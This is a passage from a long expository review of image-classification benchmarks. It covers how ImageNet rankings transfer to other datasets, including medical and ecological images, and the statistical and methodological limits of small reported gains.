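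These training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point, but their effect on the features was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The harm was much smaller after fine-tuning, and dropout sometimes helped there. Still, researchers who choose settings by ImageNet accuracy alone could gain a fraction of a point and not notice that their features had become much worse.

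Training on ImageNet first helped very little on two datasets, one of cars and one of aircraft. The network Inception v4 identified 93.3% of cars correctly after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, 12,455 compared with 8,144, but it sorts them into only ten broad classes such as "sports car". The car dataset has 196 classes by make, model and year, so a network must learn details that it did not need for ImageNet. The network's design still mattered, since Inception v4 was the best on both datasets with or without ImageNet training.

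### ImageNot

All 12 of those datasets were smaller than ImageNet, most of them far smaller. Salaudeen and Hardt asked whether researchers would have made the same progress if a different dataset of ImageNet's size had been the standard. They built such a dataset from LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind as LAION-400M.

ImageNot takes its classes from the WordNet nouns that appear in its source captions. It excludes nouns that belong to an ImageNet class, have too few pictures, are likely to bring up unsafe images, or have narrower terms below them in the WordNet tree. A language model that had never trained on ImageNet then compared the captions with the nouns' dictionary definitions. The 1,000 nouns with the closest matches, including "cleats" and "batter", became the classes, each with 1,000 training images. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell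 ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet: EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet-152, Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Since Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect, they might have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if a network failed to train at all.

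The scores were much lower than on ImageNet, ranging from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for EfficientNet, compared with 57% and 85%. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each accuracy by AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets nearly matched. EfficientNet was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both, and the correlation across all the designs was 0.99.

How similar the gains look depends on the measure. EfficientNet removed about two-thirds of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet but only a third on ImageNot. Wrong labels probably account for some of the difference, because no model can be expected to predict them.

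This is the best evidence that the big advances on ImageNet weren't specific to ImageNet, but it is weaker evidence about small ones. Some of the nine designs, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet, have very similar accuracies on ImageNet, so chance differences between training runs could change their order. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design three times on CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but most of the best designs were too close in accuracy to rank reliably. They had also chosen the designs from popular software collections, and designks usually get into those because people find them useful on their own data, so a method that raised ImageNet scores and failed everywhere else would probably not have been among the nine.

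Networks adapted to CIFAR-10 did better if they had first been trained on ImageNet rather than ImageNot, especially when only the last layer was changed. Careful labels seem to matter more for learning good features than for finding out which design is best.

Language model researchers have begun to draw a similar distinction between how well a finished model performs and how well it can learn. In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) give every model the same training for a benchmark before scoring it, and find that model rankings then become more similar across benchmarks. They still recommend ordinary testing for anyone who wants to use a model as it is.

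## Whether gains carry over to scientific, medical and industrial images

Nearly all the pictures in those transfer tests came from the web, as ImageNet's did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, traced the 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues had used and found that only a few flower photographs came from elsewhere. ImageNot's pictures also come from the web. Doctors looking for eye disease and biologists counting animals work with very different pictures, often taken by a special camera set up for that purpose.

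### Six practical datasets

Fang and colleagues chose six datasets, each collected for a particular use. The images show animals that set off automatic cameras, retinas with signs of diabetic eye disease, proteins under a microscope, possible melanomas, diseased cassava leaves, and land seen from a satellite. The researchers fine-tuned 19 networks already trained on ImageNet on each dataset, searching widely for the best training settings each time.

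The table gives the results for four of these networks, with their ImageNet accuracy in brackets. All scores have a maximum of 100. The last column gives the expected gain for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among the 14 networks above 70%.

| Dataset | AlexNet (56.5%) | VGG-16 (73.4%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (82.5%) | EfficientNet B4 (83.4%) | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (accuracy) | 63.6 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
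| Eye disease (kappa) | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins (F1) | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma (AUC) | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaves (accuracy) | 82.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images (accuracy) | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

Kappa measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises a wrong grade more the further off it is. The F1 score penalises both missed proteins and false alarms, and is averaged so that rare proteins count as much as common ones. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random melanoma higher than a random harmless lesion, so guessing gets 50%.

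Every score rose from AlexNet to VGG-16, a 2014 network. After that, progress on most of the datasets nearly stopped. EfficientNet B4 is ten points more accurate than VGG-16 on ImageNet but did worse on four of the six datasets. ConvNeXt-tiny is slightly less accurate than EfficientNet B4 on ImageNet, yet it beat VGG-16 on all six, sometimes narrowly. Newer designs can therefore do better on practical images, but ImageNet scores are a poor guide to which ones do.

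A lack of progress means little if the scores can't go any higher. That is probably the case for the satellite images, where most networks got more than 99% right. The eye disease scores can still go higher. That dataset comes from a Kaggle contest, whose winners reached a kappa of 0.936 on the contest's test images by combining several models and using extra data, while the networks that Fang and colleagues submitted reached at most 0.900.

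Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped more on this contest than a newer architecture did. Rotating the retinal images and varying their colours raised ResNet-50's kappa from 0.867 to 0.900. In separate runs with the same augmentation, the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890 and ResNet-50 scored 0.896.

Augmentation, which alters the training images, doesn't reliably raise accuracy on the camera-trap images either. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with RandAugment, which alters each picture at random, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.6%. But RandAugment made no clear difference to two vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to patches of an image. Using another method, AugMix, during ImageNet training raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points but slightly lowered its accuracy on the camera traps.

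### The effect of comparing only strong models

Among the 14 networks with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the score on a practical dataset ranged from 0.05 for satellite images to 0.44 for melanoma. These correlations are much lower than those for everyday photographs, partly because leaving out the weaker networks lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same.

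Suppose each extra point on ImageNet brings 0.4 points on another dataset, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the models' ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.4\,s}{\sqrt{(0.4\,s)^2 + 2.5^2}}$$

This gives 0.79 for a broad collection of models with $s = 8$ and 0.54 for a collection of strong models with $s = 4$. An extra point of ImageNet accuracy predicts the same gain in both cases, but the scatter is larger relative to the differences between the strong models.

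These numbers are close to the real ones for the camera traps. The correlation across all 19 networks is 0.79. Keeping only the 14 strongest reduces the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy from 8.1 points to 3.9, which alone should lower the correlation to a little over 0.5. It actually falls to 0.17, because the gain per ImageNet point also falls, from 0.39 to 0.11. This further drop could be chance, since with only 14 networks the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6.

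The gain per ImageNet point is better evidence than the correlation, because narrowing the range of ImageNet accuracies doesn't systematically change it. For eye disease, even at the top of the gain's 95% interval, ten more points on ImageNet would raise kappa by only about 0.01.

### Medical images

Two earlier studies had reached similar conclusions about medicine. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared two standard ImageNet networks with much smaller ones they built from four or five simple layers. The table gives their results for detecting diabetic eye disease from retina photographs.

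| Network | Parameters | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | AUC, trained from scratch | AUC, trained on ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 92.0% | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception v3 | 22.9 million | 93.9% | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Largest small network | 8.5 million | 77.5% | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Tiniest small network | 1.1 million | 73.5% | 95.8 | 95.8 |

The gap between the big and small networks shrank from about 20 points on ImageNet to less than one point of AUC. The big networks were still slightly better, by more than the variation between training runs. But when only 5,000 retina photographs were available, a small network trained from scratch beat ResNet-50 trained the same way, 93.6 to 92.2. Training on ImageNet first raised ResNet-50's score in this setting to 94.6 but barely helped the small networks.

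Raghu and colleagues point out that diagnosing disease from medical images is very different from classifying ImageNet photographs. An ImageNet photograph usually has one obvious subject, while the signs of disease in a retinal image can be a few tiny red dots. The standard ImageNet networks also devote many of their parameters to telling 1,000 classes apart, while a diagnosis may involve only five.

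*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) tested 16 well-known networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and AUC on CheXpert was 0.06 for networks trained on ImageNet first and 0.08 for networks trained from scratch.

The figure of 0.06 isn't very informative because the AUCs of those networks ranged only from 0.853 to 0.866. Each had a margin of error of about 0.013 either way, so the test could hardly rank them. The networks trained from scratch are better evidence because they differed more, from 0.814 for MobileNet V2 to 0.866 for Inception v3. ImageNet accuracy still didn't predict their order, although with only 16 networks a true correlation of around 0.5 remains possible.

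Ke and colleagues found that networks designed partly by automated search on ImageNet, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, typically did worse on the X-rays than the older ResNet and DenseNet families. They suggest that the search had fitted these designs too closely to ImageNet. They may be right about the designs, but training the networks on ImageNet first removed most of the difference, and a version of EfficientNet then tied for the highest AUC in the study.

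The problem may extend beyond accuracy to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that lessons about calibration from ImageNet carried over only partly to biomedical images.

### Five hundred random designs

Famous networks differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which differences matter. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) instead generated 500 random convolutional networks that needed about the same amount of computation but had different depths, widths and internal groupings. They trained every network from scratch on ImageNet and on each of eight other datasets, then compared the rankings.

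| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | Rank correlation with an ImageNet subset of similar class count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Landscapes and streets | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
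| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The result for concrete means little, because every network had an error below 0.5%. The negative correlations are more surprising, because designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do worse than average on those datasets.

Visual similarity to ImageNet doesn't explain the pattern. Pictures of museum beetles gave almost the same ranking of networks as ImageNet, while ordinary landscapes gave nearly the opposite ranking. The insect dataset has the most classes after ImageNet, so Tuggener and colleagues tested whether the number of classes was responsible. They trained the same 500 networks on random subsets of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 classes. The ranking for 100 classes was very close to the original, but the ranking for two classes was almost unrelated to it. Using the subset with the closest class count for each dataset, instead of full ImageNet,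 raised the average correlation across the eight datasets from 0.19 to 0.51.

Because smaller subsets also contain fewer pictures, a control experiment kept all 1,000 classes but only ten pictures of each. The improvement was much smaller, so most of the effect comes from the number of classes.

The figure for CIFAR-10 seems to contradict the studies in which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ranked models alike. A likely reason is the choice of networks. AlexNet and EfficientNet are separated by years of improvements, whereas these 500 networks differ mainly in how they arrange a fixed amount of computation. Large advances can carry over to CIFAR-10 even if the best arrangement of layers doesn't. Poor training doesn't explain the discrepancy. The original CIFAR-10 errors were high, at 18% to 40%, but longer training brought the best below 10% without strengthening the correlation.

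### ImageNet as a starting point

Training on ImageNet can still help with a practical task, even if ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose a network for it. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues measured this in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), using a set of 19 tasks called VTAB. Four are "specialized" tasks that use images from medical equipment, satellites or aircraft. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and one trained on ImageNet first, with a pet photograph task included for comparison.

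| Task | Scratch, 1,000 examples | ImageNet first, 1,000 examples | Scratch, all examples | ImageNet first, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 77.0% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 73.4% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Land use from satellites | 91.5% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Aerial scenes | 59.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Pet breeds | 48.0% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

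With 1,000 labelled examples, ImageNet training helped on all four specialized tasks, though never as much as on pet photos. With the full datasets it barely helped, and on tissue slides it made the network worse. VTAB also includes "structured" tasks, such as counting objects. When Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on VTAB, scores on these tasks correlated at only about 0.7 with the overall scores, so the choice of tasks affects which model ranks first.

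In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) found that training on ImageNet raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.9% on skin lesions and from 92.0% to 94.2% on satellite images, compared with the best method that used no outside data. They found that it lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.2% on medieval manuscripts, because those pictures were too different from ImageNet's for the training to help.

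About half the papers on learning from few examples had used CIFAR-10, so Brigato and colleagues retested ten methods designed for this task on everyday pictures, birds, skin lesions, satellite images and manuscripts. Only one, Harmonic Networks, clearly beat an ordinary network with carefully chosen settings, and it did so on all five datasets. Another method, Distilling Visual Priors, did about as well as Harmonic Networks on a small sample of CIFAR-10 pictures, where it beat the ordinary network by 2.6 points, but it did worse than the ordinary network on the skin lesions, satellite images and manuscripts.

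### Ecology

Most of these studies used networks from before 2022. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 more recent vision transformers on nine ecology tasks, with 3.1 million images in total. The tasks include identifying pressed plants, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying the behaviour of zebras and giraffes in drone video.

ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores on ecology tasks. The rank correlation was 0.55 for all 46 models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet, though another passage in the paper has it falling from 0.82 to 0.55. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks and AIMv2 only 36.9. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, matched DINOv2's average with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.0%. However, among the best models from each family, SigLIP 2 scored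 highest on both ImageNet and the ecology tasks.

Stevens also estimates how often the model that does better on ImageNet does worse on ecology, using the formula $(1-\rho)/2$. This gives about 22% of pairs for all models and 30% for the stronger ones. But the formula is exact for a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. The paper reports Spearman's coefficient, which compares the ranks themselves and usually has a higher value for the same data. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of misordered pairs is

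$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

A Spearman correlation of 0.55 then corresponds to about 31% of pairs being ordered wrongly, and 0.42 to about 36%. ImageNet is therefore probably a worse guide than the paper's own percentages suggest, though still better than picking at random, which would be wrong half the time.

For the stronger models, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.15 to 0.65, which corresponds to misordering 27% to 45% of pairs. The interval for all models, 0.45 to 0.64, lies within that range, so the data don't clearly show that ImageNet has become less useful among the best models. Narrowing the range of models would have lowered the correlation somewhat in any case.

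A more serious limitation is that BioBench trains only a simple classifier on each model's fixed features. Stevens acknowledges that this underestimates what fine-tuning could achieve. The best model scored 9.2 at recognising beluga whales, while a system built for that task had reached 66.5. When Zhai and colleagues compared fixed features with fine-tuning on VTAB, the two methods often ranked models differently, especially on the specialized and structured tasks.

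Even with fixed features, the result depends on which layers the classifier uses. In *DDxBasis* (2026), four models differed by 9.0 to 27.3 points on five medical datasets when a classifier used only their last layer, but by 0.4 to 8.2 points when it combined several layers. A model trained on medical images was best on every dataset with the last layer alone, but with several layers DINOv3, a general model, beat it on three and tied on a fourth. BioBench's ranking may therefore partly reflect how accessible each model's useful information is to a simple classifier.

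### Why everyday photographs gave a different answer

The strong models' narrow range of ImageNet accuracy can't fully explain why correlations were so weak on practical images. Kornblith and colleagues' networks covered an even narrower range and still had an almost perfect correlation after fine-tuning. Averaging over 12 datasets removed some of the noise from that result, but Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 alone with their own procedure.

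That control makes it unlikely that their fine-tuning method produced the weak results. It is also evidence against the number of classes being the main cause, since CIFAR-10 has only ten. Tuggener and colleagues found that class count matters, but for networks trained from scratch. When they started from ImageNet-trained weights, the correlations rose most on the datasets where this improved accuracy most. Fine-tuned networks start with features learned on ImageNet, so a network that does well on ImageNet has an advantage wherever those features are useful.

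The remaining explanation is that the images themselves differ, but nobody has identified which of their properties matters. Fang and colleagues measured how far each dataset was from ImageNet by comparing the features a network extracted from both. Their practical datasets were mostly further away than the web datasets, yet the protein images were the furthest and had the largest gain per point of ImageNet accuracy.

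Fang and colleagues suspect that a large enough model trained on enough of the web can do well on any web dataset, but may not do well on the kinds of images that nobody posts there. Their tests of CLIP only partly support this. The largest CLIP model, which also used larger images, beat all 19 ImageNet networks on all six practical datasets. With the ResNet-50 design, training on CLIP's web data helped on three of these datasets and hurt on the other three.

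The practical datasets seem to share something that ImageNet lacks. On four of the six, the networks' average score on the other five predicted their ranking better than ImageNet accuracy did. For cassava leaves, the rank correlation was 0.89 with the average and 0.52 with ImageNet, and for eye disease it was 0.72 and 0.30. Someone choosing a network to diagnose plant disease would have done better to use its average score on the other practical datasets, which included images of retinas, proteins and wildlife from camera traps, than its ImageNet score.

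## What a gain on these benchmarks can and cannot establish

AlexNet and VGG-16 are 17 points apart on ImageNet, but most papers report much smaller gains. Suppose a researcher invents a new way to train a network, and it raises the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%. The usual argument from such a result goes like this:

1. The new method scored higher than the old one, the baseline.
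2. The difference is real and not just luck.
3. The researcher tuned the baseline as carefully as the new method.
4. The score reflects how well a model does the task.
5. The new method would also beat the baseline on other data.
6. Therefore the new method is better at image classification.

Anyone with the code can check the two scores, but a higher score isn't always due to the method. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 papers on evaluation problems across machine learning and found that two programs for the same method often have undocumented differences. Standard software varies too, and in one test of four common libraries, only one could shrink a picture of a circle without distorting it. A researcher who copies the baseline's score from an old paper may therefore be comparing two sets of software as well as two methods.

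### Luck

A gain of 0.3 points means 30 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images, 420 instead of 450. Each score has a margin of about 0.4 points at 95% confidence, so the scores alone can't separate the methods. The paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. A lead of 30 is significant on this test if there are no more than 311 such images. Mania and colleagues found networks that agreed on more than 97% of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves fewer than 300 in dispute, so a lead of 30 between networks that similar would just pass. If the networks' mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 830 images, and the new method would need a lead of 49.

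The paired test compares two trained networks, but the claim is about the method that produced one of them. Training involves random choices, so the same method produces a slightly different network each time. In Fregonara and colleagues' repeated CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.25 points. With that much variation, a second run of the same method will beat the first by 0.3 points or more about one time in five.

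Averaging several runs helps. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the researcher runs each method $k$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If a method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.16 points. An average gain of 0.3 points would then be fairly good evidence that the new method is better, but the researcher has to report the average. The best of five runs is typically 0.29 points above the average run, so a researcher who compared the best of five runs of the new method with a single run of the baseline would expect a gain of about 0.3 points even if the methods were equally good.

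Repeated runs show whether the method tends to do better on these particular test images, while the paired test shows whether its lead would probably hold on new images from the same source. The researcher needs both, and a 0.3-point gain can pass both only narrowly.

### Unequal tuning

Brigato and colleagues retested ten small-data methods against an ordinary network, which did well because the researchers had tuned it. With the usual settings for large datasets, it averaged 57.74% across the five datasets, worse than all ten methods. After tuning, it averaged 70.24%, and only Harmonic Networks, with 74.00%, clearly beat it.

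The usual settings were far from the best ones. On a CIFAR-10 sample with 50 images per class, the best learning rate found in one search was about a twentieth of the usual value, and the best weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) was about 50 times the usual value.

Brigato and colleagues also compared their results with those in the original papers when the setups were similar enough. The table shows each method's gain over an ordinary network, in percentage points.

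| Method | Images | Gain in the original paper | Gain over the tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR-10 sample | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR-10 sample | +8.2 | −1.3 |
| Cosine loss | Birds | +15.7 | −3.9 |
| Auxiliary Learning | Birds | +7.3 | −9.8 |

The new methods mostly scored about as well as their inventors had reported. Auxiliary Learning was the exception. Better tuning improved it by 11.5 points, but improved its baseline by 28.6. The comparison isn't exact, because the CIFAR-10 samples differed and Brigato and colleagues used a version of the test set without duplicates.

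Treating both methods the same way doesn't always make a comparison fair. The paper that introduced the cosine loss, by two of Brigato's co-authors, tuned the learning rate for both its own method and the ordinary one, but fixed the weight decay at a small value. In the retest, the cosine loss did better at six of the eight weight decay values tried. The ordinary method reached its best results only when weight decay was tuned too, so fixing it had favoured the cosine loss.

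Tuning probably matters less on the full CIFAR-10, because researchers worked out the usual settings on datasets of that size or larger. But the hypothetical gain of 0.3 points is only about a fortieth of what tuning added on the small datasets. Training details also matter on large datasets. Liao and colleagues report that in 2018 a collection of small changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by four points, putting it ahead of newer designs that were supposed to be better.

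A researcher can guard against this by giving both methods the same search budget, over every setting that matters to either, and choosing the settings on validation images. An ablation, which removes one part of the new method at a time, also helps by showing which part produces the gain.

### From the test set to the task

Freiesleben and Zezulka approach the remaining steps through the theory of psychological testing, which asks what a test score entitles anyone to conclude about the person who took it. They write the general form as

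$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ is the further assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion. The broader the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs. They separate three inferences that people often run together:

| Inference | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on new images from the same source | The test images are independent of the model, come from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
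| Extrapolation | The result also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Results are similar across datasets and informative across measures |
| Conceptualization | The result holds for the task itself, such as image classification | The benchmark captures the task, the images represent the classes, and the measure reflects success |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If one of them fails, a conclusion can still be true, but the scores don't establish it.

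Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the scheme to ImageNet. They consider generalization well supported, apart from some concern about reuse of the test set. Extrapolation fails for error rates, which change a lot from one dataset to another, but it is much easier to defend for model rankings, because models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere. They find conceptualization plausible within limits, mainly the single label per image and the top-5 measure.

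That fits the results on everyday photographs but is too generous for medical and other practical images, where ImageNet scores often ranked strong models poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka also write that the three generalization conditions are enough to draw conclusions about which learning algorithms produce better models. The small-data results show that such conclusions also require equal tuning, because even a perfectly accurate score for a trained network can lead readers to credit the wrong method.

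Conceptualization is the weakest step for the invented gain. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and its images are tiny and each show one prominent object. A method could classify 30 more images correctly just by getting better at telling cats from dogs. Some of the gain could also come from the 54 test images with doubtful labels. The researcher can easily check both possibilities by looking at the few hundred images that the two networks classify differently.

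It is harder to check whether a gain extrapolates to other datasets without more experiments. Liao and colleagues distinguish algorithm transfer, where a particular method also beats its baseline on a second dataset, from learning problem transfer, where progress on one dataset goes with progress on another across methods in general. Most of the reassuring evidence about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is about learning problem transfer, and it comes from models that are far apart in accuracy. That evidence makes it somewhat more likely that a 0.3-point gain will carry over, but the method itself still has to be tested on the other dataset.

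If the gain holds up across repeated runs, in the paired test and under equal tuning, the researcher can fairly claim that the method improves this network on images like CIFAR-10's. To call the method better at image classification in general, the researcher would also have to test it on other datasets and with other networks.

### The benchmark lottery

Which method looks better also depends on which datasets researchers use. Dehghani and colleagues call this the benchmark lottery. A method needs to suit the benchmarks its field happens to have accepted, and it needs to appear when it fits well with the techniques already in use.

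"The Benchmark Lottery" shows that the top-ranked model can change depending on which tasks count towards the overall score. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, has eight tasks, four of which can be chosen in 70 ways. Among about 55 models, six came first on at least one of these selections. On the Long Range Arena, which tests transformers on long inputs, the overall winner didn't come first on any of the five tasks the paper lists.

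Results on images were similar. On VTAB, the rankings from single tasks had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. A correlation of 0.60 means that a single task orders about one in five pairs of models differently from the full set of tasks.

These comparisons are mostly between strong models on deliberately varied tasks, so they don't contradict the stable rankings on everyday photographs. They suggest that if the field had adopted a different standard dataset, a different model could have ranked first among close competitors.

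A fixed benchmark also limits selective reporting. Dehghani and colleagues warn that in fields without one, such as recommender systems, researchers can choose a dataset and setup to fit their method. Someone who tries six obscure datasets and reports only the two that worked can claim an improvement much more easily. This is harder to do when reviewers expect a CIFAR-10 result.

### For and against relying on a few datasets

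In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can stand for a general ability such as vision. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and finally a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

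Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet has the same problem. Fei-Fei Li described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", but its categories came from a dictionary and its pictures from the web. They cite a study which found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures, even for everyday things like spices. They think a larger dataset wouldn't help, because the mistake is to present any dataset as independent of context.

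Koch and colleagues also fear that relying on a few datasets distorts what a field counts as progress. In the 1960s, work on chess similarly led AI researchers to focus on methods for searching through possible moves and to neglect other problems and approaches.

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in his 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which he summarises in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual criticisms, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world. But benchmarks still drove a decade of progress in image classification, even though researchers broke the statistical rule that a test set should be kept out of model development. Hardt argues that this worked because model rankings carry over to other datasets even though scores don't. The ranking is enough for an engineer who only wants to know which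 of two designs to build on.

Much of this is compatible with what Raji and colleagues say. A ranking can be a good guide to which network to develop further without showing whether computers can see. Sharing datasets makes results comparable and also leads people to examine the data. They have checked the labels, duplicates and test sets of these four datasets far more thoroughly than those of most others.

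The main disagreement is about what researchers would have found had they concentrated less on these benchmarks. Stable rankings show that methods developed on ImageNet keep their order on similar data, but not how good other methods might have become. Researchers had little reason to spend years improving an approach that started out badly on ImageNet. Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks more a matter of hindsight than a scientific lesson. No one can observe how computer vision would have developed otherwise, so the fear that benchmarks distorted progress is plausible but very hard to measure.

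### New test sets

The most direct way to deal with an overused test set is to collect a new one. Tests on new images showed that years of reuse had done little harm to the rankings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But new test sets are much less useful for checking small gains. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, so a lead of 0.3 points is only six images. Even if the two networks agreed on 97% of the images, the new method would need a lead of about 13 images to pass the paired test.

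A new test set therefore has to be about as large as the old one, which makes labelling expensive. One way to save money is to collect fewer labels per image. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from Hardt's institute, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best choice for benchmarking is a single label per image. This advice is less helpful if the annotators share misconceptions, as many of ImageNet's probably did about its animals.

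New images from the same source also do nothing about the source's limits, such as CIFAR-10's narrow range of classes.

### Suites of many datasets

Testing on several datasets addresses that problem directly. Liao and colleagues counted the datasets used in a random sample of 103 papers from four leading conferences between 2016 and 2021. The papers used 4.1 datasets on average, but more than 65% used three or fewer.

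Several small gains can be more convincing than one. If two methods were equally good, the new one would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning on each of five independent datasets. This assumes that the researcher chose the datasets in advance and reports all of them.

Difficulties start when someone combines the results into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about voting, then applies to any suite that uses only the order of the models on each task. If the tasks can rank the models in any way at all, no method of combining the rankings can meet three reasonable demands at once:

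- No single task decides the result alone.
- A model that wins on every task also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

Many suites violate the last demand because they rank models by how often they beat the others. Suppose models A, B and C compete on nine tasks. The order is A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. If we compare every pair on every task, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. Now someone enters model D, a slightly worse copy of B that comes directly behind B on every task. B beats D nine times and A beats it only six times, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though neither model has changed.

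*Beyond Arrow* (2026) lists other voting rules that researchers have proposed for benchmarks, such as the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Arrow's theorem also applies to these rules, as long as the tasks can produce any combination of rankings.

Averaging scores avoids the problem of extra models but has another weakness. Zhang and Hardt imagine replacing some of a task's labels with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the differences between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average. They searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most, and compared the change with the suite's diversity,

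$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of models, $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all the tasks, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. $W$ is 0 when every task ranks the models in the same order, and it approaches 1 when the tasks' rankings are unrelated.

Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmark suites gave less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measured the change in ranking. Noise could reverse the order of 54% of the pairs of models on OpenLLM, a set of tests for language models with a diversity of 0.82, compared with 11% on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16. When they split ImageNet's classes at random into 20 tasks, the ranking of 112 models was almost as stable as if they had repeated a single task 20 times.

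These are worst cases, because the search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task. Some instability is also unavoidable, because when different models do best on different tasks, the overall winner depends on how much each task counts. A suite is therefore most useful when its makers report results for each dataset, so that readers can give more weight to the datasets that resemble their own problem.

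### Benchmarks that change as models improve

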